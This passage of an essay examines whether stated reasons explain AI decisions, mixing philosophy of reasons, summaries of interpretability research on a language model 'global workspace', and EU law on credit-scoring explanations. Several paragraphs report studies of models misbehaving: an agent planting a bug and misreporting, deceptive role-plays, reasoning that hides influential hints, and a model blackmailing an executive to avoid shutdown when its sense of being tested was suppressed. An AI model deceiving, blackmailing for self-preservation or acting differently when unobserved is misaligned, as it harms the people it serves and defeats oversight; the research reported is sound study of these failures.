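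Unlike the loan network, however, the doctor can consider a sign that she didn't mention, if a colleague suggests it, and say whether it matters and why. If he tells her that the lamp makes everyone look pale, she can disregard the patient's colour and think again. She could therefore state most of her reasons, even if she states only a few and is unsure how much each one counted. This is less true of a panel member who "didn't warm to" a candidate. If the candidate's accent put her off, she would probably deny that it was a reason. So in the human cases, some decisions made from many small influences have reasons behind them, while for others people supply reasons afterwards.

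*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* accepts that people also rely heavily on shortcuts, but argues that a model deserves less trust than a mind that uses fewer of them, because the model's genuine understanding is mixed with so many shallow heuristics. That may be right, but it is hard to check because nobody has counted how many heuristics a doctor, for example, uses to form an impression of a patient.

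### Weak considerations and weak correlates

The doctor's signs and the panel member's dislike of an accent differ in whether they count in favour of the decision. The same question arises for the loan applicant's sixty adverse features. In one version of the case, the features respond to facts such as a small overdraft in March, a late phone bill, and a cut in her working week from 40 hours to 36. Each is a slight reason to doubt that she can repay. In another version, they respond to her typing her name in lower case, using an old phone, and applying at three in the morning. Suppose applicants who do any one of these things default slightly more often than those who don't. Each is then weak evidence about whether she will repay, but none is a point against lending to her.

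To tell the two versions apart, engineers need to consider what would happen if the fact a feature represents were different, because intervening on the network lowers the score by 0.03 per feature in both. Getting her hours back would make the applicant better able to repay, whereas applying at noon would raise her score without making her better able to repay. Missed payments are a harder case because they too are partly just evidence about her, but they are also instances of what the bank is worried about, and she can explain how they came about. The arithmetic heuristics mostly count as considerations. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, this shows that their sum ends in 5, even if it plays only a small part in the network's answer.

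If the sixty features respond to real considerations, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that her finances show many small signs of strain and that none is serious by itself. It can name a few, as long as it presents them as examples and not as the main reasons. If the features respond only to correlates, any four that the bank names will mislead her, and she might change something irrelevant to her finances, such as the time of day she applies. The bank could then tell her only that it trusts the total.

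A real network would probably respond to both considerations and correlates. Suppose 18 of the adverse features respond to considerations and 42 to correlates, while all 20 favourable features respond to considerations. The bank could list 18 true and relevant points against the applicant, and the list would look thorough. But those 18 features contribute only −0.54, while the favourable ones contribute +0.6. If the network had used only considerations, she would have scored +0.06 and got the loan.

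## Whether the reasons a model reports govern what it does

Unlike the loan network, a language model can report reasons for its output. Suppose the bank's staff ask one to review an application, and it recommends refusal "because she missed three payments". Engineers could check whether the missed payments were among the causes of the recommendation. But a stated reason can also govern what the speaker does afterwards, even if it is false. For example, a man who left a party because he was bored might sincerely say that he left because he is giving up drinking. The next evening, he may turn down a glass of wine because of what he said.

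### Giving a reason as a commitment

The philosopher Robert Brandom, who builds on Sellars, develops a theory of this in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, anyone who asserts something commits herself to the claim and to whatever follows from it. She must also defend the claim if someone has grounds to challenge it. If she can, she is entitled to the claim, and others may rely on her word and refer challenges back to her.

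Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because he missed three payments. This commits her to the claims that he missed them and that missing three payments is a good enough reason to refuse a loan. She therefore ought to refuse the next applicant who has missed three payments, unless she can point to a relevant difference. If the applicant shows that a clerk entered someone else's arrears in his file, she is no longer entitled to claim that he missed the payments. If she tells a colleague that missed payments don't matter, her commitments are incompatible and she can't be entitled to both.

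In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, each person in a conversation keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to, and updates that score with every new claim. People's scores can differ. For example, the applicant knows about the clerk's mistake, so he counts the officer as committed to the claim about missed payments but not entitled to it. Her manager, who hasn't heard about the mistake, counts her as both. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red undertakes no commitments, because it doesn't understand what follows from the claim, such as that the thing is not green.

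The officer's statement commits her even if something else caused her decision. But people don't always do what they are committed to doing, so it is an empirical question whether stating a reason makes someone more likely to act on it.

### Confabulation and the equal opacity argument

People are often wrong about what caused their own choices. In a "choice blindness" experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

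Some philosophers, including Zerilli and Cameron Buckner, use findings like this to defend automated decisions. Their argument, known as the equal opacity argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and make up plausible reasons afterwards.
2. We usually accept those reasons as good enough.
3. It would be unfair to hold machines to a higher standard.
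4. So we should also accept plausible reasons from machines, even if they do not fully describe what caused the output.

Uwe Peters objects in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) that some defenders of the argument go from saying people are often mistaken about their reasons to saying human decisions are never more transparent than automated ones. He also thinks they overlook that people who state a reason often do more than report what they find in their minds. According to research on "mindshaping", such people also commit themselves to thinking and acting in ways that fit the reason, which makes them easier for others to predict. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons.

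A participant in the experiment might say that he chose a face because he likes the earrings, although the face he really chose had none. If Peters is right, the participant may then start to favour faces with earrings, so the reason he invented becomes a fair guide to his later choices. LIME has no such effect, because it is separate from the network it explains, and its explanations don't change how the network behaves. Peters worries that explanations of this kind mislead people, who reasonably expect anyone who gives a reason to keep acting on it.

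He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and allows that automated ones may be more accurate or trustworthy overall. Self-regulation also does little to help the person who asked for the reason. If a panel member rejects a candidate for his accent but tells him that he lacked experience with budgets, she may judge every later candidate on that experience. Her stated reason then predicts her later decisions well, but it is still not why she rejected him.

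A language model differs from LIME because the same network produces both the decisions and the reasons. Its earlier words also become part of its input, so if it has written that people who move often are hard to trace, that sentence can affect its decision about the next applicant in the same conversation. The effect ends with the conversation. For a model's reasons to govern its decisions more lastingly, what it is disposed to say would have to stay connected to what it does across conversations, including when nobody asks it for reasons. Researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of such a connection in July 2026.

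### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) seeks to identify the internal states that a model is poised to put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, relies on how a language model passes information from layer to layer. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token it could produce next.

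To build the lens for a middle layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the list at that layer would change the final list, both at the same token and at all later ones. For tiny changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it. They then average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of (change in the final list, now or later ÷ change in the middle list)

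To read a particular state *h* from that layer, they skip the remaining layers and use the average table instead:

score for each token = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the list, and "softmax" turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point.

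Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in one text, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third. The average is 0.3, so a push in that direction generally raises the word's score. A push in another direction might change the score by +0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. These effects are larger, but they average zero, so the lens does not register them.

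The lens gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The J-space consists of the states that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations at any layer, and has meaningful contents only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end.

### Testing what the J-space does

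The lens picks out states by their effect on words, so it would be no surprise if those states affected what a model reports. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether they also affect its reasoning. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers first tested reports by asking the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model named rugby. To test whether representations outside the J-space could also change the answer, they recorded the model's full internal representation of various concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside made up only 6 to 7% of the representation. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped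 the rest.

The reasoning test used questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with the replacement chosen at random, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

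Swaps of the middle step worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some "8", so that the swap simply inserts a new answer. In another test, the researchers represented the middle steps without using the lens. Swapping the part of these representations inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped its effects from re-entering the J-space.

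A single swap can also change several answers at once. When "China" replaced "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. This is modest evidence that a change in one of the model's representations carries over to its consequences, which would not happen with Brandom's parrot. The evidence is only modest because the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens.

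Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, but some outsiders have checked them. It published comments from several experts as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the evidence from reasoning tasks especially convincing.

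### Where reports and behaviour separate

Gurnee and colleagues found that much of what a model does doesn't pass through the J-space, which limits how well its reports can predict its behaviour. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passages were in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue a passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish, so its answer about the language did not govern the language it wrote in.

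They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing its ten most active directions at each token over a range of layers. With the strongest suppression, accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell to nearly zero, and summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions, and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps contained information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

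A loan recommendation may or may not depend on the J-space. If the model works out that the nurse moves for her job, that her employer can find her, and that her short address history therefore doesn't matter, it probably needs the J-space. If it sorts applications into good and bad risks, as it sorts film reviews into positive and negative, it may not. It could then give "missed payments" as its reason even though that reason had no effect on the processes that produced the recommendation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, claims that researchers can now distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from its automatic ones. The research paper is more cautious and says that its authors cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space.

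In their comments, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this with human introspection, which they think gives us access mainly to slow, step-by-step thinking. They suggest that Claude's description of adding numbers by the schoolbook method may be a machine version of choice blindness, though they say this isn't yet well documented. One lens result partly fits their suggestion. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, so a model might be able to report its intermediate results accurately and still be wrong about how it got from 4 and 17 to 21.

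### Training a model on what it would say

Gurnee and colleagues also used their theory to change a model's behaviour. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts it. They call their method counterfactual reflection training, and tried it on Haiku 4.5:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, let the model begin each one, and stopped it at a random point.
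2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection without them.

The model was trained only to write the reflections, not to behave better in the tasks. In later tests, nobody asked it to reflect, and it wrote no reflections.

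One test used 27 long records in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and planted one itself. The model had to continue each record with a short progress report. Another used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risks to increase fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive). The researchers then used the lens to find words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth", and removed their directions from both versions of the model.

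| Average dishonesty score | Planted bugs | Deceptive roles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the test with planted bugs, removing the directions reversed most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, so the training seems to have worked mainly through these representations. The role-play results are less clear. The trained model became more deceptive when the directions were removed, but so did the untrained one, and the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement there must have come from something else.

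Nanda liked the experiment, but thinks it gives little support to the researchers' theory, since other theories of how language models work could also have suggested it. For example, the training might have taught the model that it is playing an honest character. Its reflections and its conduct would then both express that character, but what it would say wouldn't govern what it does. The removal test doesn't rule this out, because the model might use the same representations to play an honest character.

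A more specific principle would be a better test. The bank could train a model to say, if interrupted, that payments missed because of the bank's own computer failure do not count against an applicant. It could check whether the model disregards those payments when nobody interrupts, and still counts all other missed payments. A general increase in honesty would not produce this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their method can instil anything more specific than a habit of considering ethical principles.

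### Self-regulation or training by someone else

The experiment supplies part of what Peters found missing in explanation systems, because it connects what the model would say about a situation with what it does in that situation. But Peters describes a person who states a reason and then controls her own behaviour. In the experiment, Anthropic chose the principles, the situations and the questions, and an optimisation procedure changed the weights. The model stated no reasons during the tests, so it cannot have been holding itself to reasons it had given there.

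A model might still regulate itself by standards that came from outside. Children learn from their parents to say that lying is wrong, and many later hold themselves to it. This is self-regulation because a child who catches herself lying can recognise that it conflicts with what she says about lying, and correct herself. Training could produce the same ability in a model, so researchers need to find out whether a model detects such conflicts and acts on them.

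There is slight evidence that a model can detect its own failure to follow an instruction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence without thinking about some topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The topic nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Dehaene and Naccache see results like this as early signs of self-monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues are more tentative, because the words could be a response to the instruction not to think of something rather than to the failure.

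The evidence on self-correction is less favorable to the model. In another experiment, the researchers found out which of two options the model preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its answer in favor of the other option and let the model continue. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. The researchers did not show that "BUT" affected anything. By contrast, when they started its answer with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preferences, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

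This looks much like the photograph experiment, since the model justified a choice that somebody else had made for it. It also makes Peters's claim harder to test within a single conversation. Suppose the model writes that it refused the nurse because she is hard to trace, and then treats the next twenty applicants accordingly. It may be holding itself to its reason, or merely continuing the text in front of it. To find out which, the bank could give another copy of the model a different reason, written by a member of staff but presented as the model's own. If that copy follows the planted reason just as consistently, even against its usual judgement, the model's consistency is not evidence that it is regulating itself.

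It is also unclear how far one successful case would generalise. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection of comments, accept that language models have some representations they can both report and use in reasoning. They are not yet convinced that these form a unified system, and think different ones might become available by separate routes. In that case, a principle that governed a model's reports about software might not influence its loan recommendations, even if the model would state the principle in both settings.

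If an applicant only wants to know how the bank will treat her next time, it may not matter whether the model regulates itself or Anthropic has trained it to be consistent. The difference matters more if she wants to hold someone to the reason. In Brandom's terms, someone must have undertaken the commitment, and a developer can make the model consistent without the model or the bank undertaking it.

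### What stated reasons leave out

Other research gives reason to doubt that models' stated reasons match their decisions even at the time they make them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other language models graded the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people.

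The researchers then compared the stage of each justification with the stage that best fitted the choice. The two matched fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, consistently gave high-principled justifications for choices that the graders associated with lower stages. Large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1, showed the smallest gap. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that models have picked up the rhetoric of mature moral thinking without the development behind it.

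The mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because a choice alone does not indicate a stage of moral reasoning. A man might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he respects the chemist's rights, and we would need to know his reason to identify his stage. The study also involved no interventions, so it can't show what produced the choices or the justifications. Still, it is a reason for caution about reflection training. A model that has learned to write good reflections may not have learned to act on them, so developers have to test its conduct separately, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

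Experiments that change a known influence on the answer are more informative. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Reasoning that omitted the hint could still have been a good argument for the answer, but like the second bank's letter, it left out something that had changed the outcome.

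The J-space can sometimes reveal such omissions. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The unmodified model never blackmailed him, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. When researchers removed these and similar representations, it sometimes did. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Nanda is more hesitant, because removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes early in an answer affects what it does later.

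Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would catch every omission. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, some of its readings make no sense, and a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related, so it might not distinguish an applicant who paid late from one whose guarantor paid late.

The bank could still use swaps to test a reason the model gave. Suppose the model recommends refusal and says the reason is that the applicant paid late. Engineers could replace "late" with "early" in the J-space and see whether the recommendation and the reason change. If both change, the same representation probably influences both. If only the reason changes, the model is doing what it did when it called a passage French but continued it in Spanish, and the reason it gave is a poor guide to how it will treat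 the next applicant.

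## Whether disclosing a mechanism meets the European right to an explanation

A bank in the European Union may owe an explanation to an applicant it rejects, whether or not its neural network has reasons. One duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and another comes from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems. Neither law mentions features or circuits. Whether a mechanistic account is enough depends on how courts interpret phrases such as "meaningful information about the logic involved".

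### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. An organisation may not base the decision on data revealing ethnic origin or certain other sensitive data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

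Article 15 lets people ask what an organisation does with their data. If it makes automated decisions of this kind, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision itself, and recitals help interpret a law but don't create rights. This left room for disagreement over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation at all, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, describes.

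### When a score counts as a decision

The loan network refuses everyone who scores 0 or below, so its refusals are clearly automated decisions. The answer is less clear when one company calculates the score and another decides. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its customers made the actual decisions.

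The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay. SCHUFA did this automatically, and the German court had found that banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. The score was therefore an automated decision in its own right. The judges reasoned that otherwise OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

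A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how heavily banks rely on the scores. Suppose the bank in the loan case has an officer confirm the network's refusals. If she confirms 99 out of every 100, the score probably still counts as the decision. If she reads the files and overturns 30 out of every 100, the bank can argue that she makes the decisions, so Article 15(1)(h) may not apply.

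### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what people can demand when the right does apply. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it went to court claiming that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. In October 2019 a federal court found that what D&B had told her was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

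D&B still provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
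- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value D&B had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data would receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profile treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

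The Vienna court sent the CJEU six questions, some with many parts. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether such information includes how much each input influenced the rating and why CK received the rating she did. It asked whether the information must be good enough for her to contest the decision effectively, and whether she must be able to check that the decision was based on it. It also asked what to do if the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could exclude access, as a general rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

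### The answers

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. D&B had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data to produce her credit profile. The main purpose of the right is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to give their point of view and contest the decision. The judges thought those rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons that led to the decision.

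They ruled that sending CK a complex mathematical formula would not be enough, and neither would describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. She has to be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used. The complexity of its calculations did not excuse D&B from this duty.

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible if D&B told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. They said only that a court could accept such information for a profile like CK's, not that it is always enough or that companies must always provide it.

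The judges gave CK less help with checking whether the explanation was true. They said she could verify her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that D&B had to explain why the actual profile differed from the result it had given her. They did not say she must receive enough information to confirm the explanation herself.

The judges held that a company cannot refuse disclosure simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the supposedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Because this has to happen case by case, Austria could not keep its general exclusion for trade secrets.

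Twelve days later, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent the trade body for credit agencies a letter warning it to expect a high standard for explanations. A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the explanation would have to address the person's own case. The authority said it would apply the judgment immediately and could fine companies that broke the duty to provide information. The letter does not rule on any particular disclosure, so it leaves open how much detail about an individual case is enough.

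### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's remedies include a more explicit right to an explanation. This right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, a company guide, includes credit scoring among the listed uses. Someone may ask for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

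Article 86 does not require a decision to be solely automated, so it could cover refusals by a loan officer who overturns 30 of every 100 recommendations the network makes. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone refused by the network alone should therefore look to the GDPR first.

Article 86 does not define the main elements. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, recommends a generous interpretation, in which the explanation would cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome, and would let people recognise a violation of their rights. A bank might prefer a narrower one that includes only the two or three factors that counted most. Under both interpretations, the main elements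 are elements of the decision, not of the system's output. If an officer refused the nurse partly because of her score and partly because of a phone call to her landlord, the call could be a main element, but an account of the network would not mention it.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of the companies that supply and use them. For systems on the Annex III list, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

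The bank could still argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. It could also rely on Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such changes.) The second argument is stronger because Article 111 limits the application of the whole Act, including its remedies. A bank that installed its network in 2026 and left its design unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

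The AI Omnibus amends only the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, so it did not change the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes it as part of a wider package that the European Commission published in November 2025. Any change to Article 22 of the GDPR would have to come from separate legislation.

### Three disclosures for one refusal

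Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant the original score of −1.2, and she asks the bank to explain its refusal. The bank could send her the network's weights, an attribution graph, or a plain statement of the factors that counted and what would have changed the result.

| Disclosure | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Helps her contest under GDPR Article 22(3) | AI Act Article 86, if it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
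| Weights | Not enough | No | Not enough |
| Attribution graph | Not enough unless the bank translates it | Only with an expert's help | Not enough unless the bank translates it |
| Plain statement | Probably enough, if true | Yes | Probably enough, if it adds the system's role |

The weights are a complex formula. Together with her application, they determine the score completely, and an expert could use them to recalculate it, but she could not learn from them that her missed payments counted against her. The CJEU held only that a company cannot send a complex formula as its whole explanation. A simple formula might be enough, for example if the bank just subtracted 0.3 for each missed payment and added an amount based on income.

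An attribution graph omits some steps, but it resembles the detailed description of every step that the judges rejected. Even after pruning, it would be too large for most applicants to use. The bank's list of four contributions, which is the last step of such a graph, is short enough. But the list consists of features, and the applicant is entitled to know which of her personal data the bank used. A feature labelled "short address history" might also respond to her job or her phone number, so engineers would have to trace each feature back to the entries on her form.

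They would have to do the same for the 200 tiny features, even if nobody can say what those represent, because complexity does not excuse them from doing so. The tiny features can decide a case. An applicant with one missed payment, a long address history and the same income might score −0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1, where −0.2 is the tiny features' total. Without them she would score +0.1 and get the loan.

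The bank might tell the first applicant in plain words that its system refused her automatically, that her three missed payments counted most against her, and that her short time at her address also counted against her. It could add that her income counted in her favour, and that she would have got the loan with no missed payments and a longer time at her address, though neither change alone would have been enough. This explanation is close to what the judges suggested, and it concerns her own case, as the Austrian authority expects.

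The bank could edit her application and run it again to see what would have changed the result, which doesn't require looking inside the network. It should do this even if it has a mechanistic account, because correcting her record might also change some of the tiny features, while removing the missed-payments feature would not change them.

A bank can truthfully tell an applicant how different data would have changed its decision and still conceal what mattered. The two banks both gave the same woman −1.2, the first mainly for her missed payments and the second mainly for her ethnicity. If her income had contributed +1.7 instead of +0.4, she would have scored +0.1 at both, so both could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a much higher income. The second bank would not have complied by saying this, because it would have left out a principle it actually applied. If a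 court treated the combinations of names and postcodes as data revealing her ethnic origin, the bank would probably also have broken Article 22(4).

She could not discover any of this from the letter. A mechanistic account is therefore likely to be more useful to an authority or court that must decide whether a plain statement is true. The GDPR already gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their tasks, and the procedure for trade secrets lets them examine material that the applicant may not see. The engineers could give the authority the graph, and the bank could send her the plain statement. But this protects her only if the authority has the time and expertise to run its own interventions.

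Article 86 would also require an explanation of the system's role. This could matter if the second bank adopted the arrangement Buijsman recommends, in which the network approves some applicants and an officer assesses the rest without seeing their scores. That explanation should include how the system sorts applicants, which the officer's own reasons would leave out. The bank might reply that the officer did not decide "on the basis of" an output she never saw, and a court might agree.

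### Causes, reasons or the means to contest

The CJEU refers variously to the reasons that led to a decision, the principles a company applied, and "the functioning of the mechanism involved in automated decision-making". AlgoSoc reports that Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the court in the SCHUFA case, had similarly asked for both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result".

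The GDPR requires what philosophers call explanatory reasons. It does not require motivating reasons, so D&B does not have to show that its scoring system believed anything about CK or held anything against her. Normative reasons are not enough, because a company could have an excellent argument for refusing someone and still break Article 15 if the argument does not describe what the company did with her data. This is a problem for anyone who, like Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, would justify automated decisions without examining their causes. The purpose of contesting the decision determines which explanatory reasons the company must give. The explanation should mention three missed payments, because the applicant may be able to show that a clerk entered someone else's arrears. It should not include "Feature 4,112 had an activation of 3", although that describes a cause of the same refusal.

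Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, doubt that explanation tools can do what the law expects of reasons. They argue that a duty to give reasons improves human decisions because people respond to social pressure, whereas a model doesn't contemplate the consequences of its predictions. They also think a machine's explanation may not really respect the person who receives it, and does little to help her get due process. They think the tools are good at increasing trust in a system, whether or not the system deserves it.

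The last point is a fair warning about letters like the second bank's. But the GDPR places the duty to explain on the bank, whose staff do respond to pressure. If they had to tell applicants that applying at three in the morning counted against them, they might well remove that factor. Even an explanation that no human wrote can also help an applicant find a mistake in her file.

### Whether the bank must say why a factor counts

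An applicant who knows which factors counted may still want to know why they should count. The CJEU did not require D&B to tell CK why a person's address or date of birth should affect whether they get a phone contract. It came closest when it cited guidelines on the GDPR, which advise companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria they relied on. Because of the "or", a bank can apparently name a short address history as one of its criteria without explaining why it matters.

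Other parts of the GDPR do require some justification, though not in the explanation to the applicant. Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and the organisation must be able to demonstrate this. A German law that the CJEU quotes in SCHUFA was more specific. It allowed lenders to use a score only if the data were "demonstrably relevant" to predicting the behaviour by a recognised statistical method. (The German court that sent the case to Luxembourg seriously doubted whether this law was compatible with Article 22.)

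This kind of relevance is statistical, so even the way someone types her name could qualify. The German law also prohibited scores based only on address data. That rule concerns what ought to count, because it applies however well addresses predict default. But the legislature made this judgement, and the law did not require lenders to defend their other factors to the people they scored.

The bank has to tell the nurse that her short address history counted against her, and she can reply that her employer always knows where she is. If the bank's concern is that people who move often lead unsettled lives, her reply does not address it, and Article 15 does not clearly require the bank to tell her what its concern is. She could ask for a human to intervene, and an employee who considered and rejected her argument might well say why, but Article 22 does not expressly require this. Recital 71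 mentions an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment". If courts took that to include the employee's answer to her argument, the bank would have to say why moving often should count against a nurse whose employer can find her.

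## Whether a mechanism meets duties to state reasons for credit and public decisions

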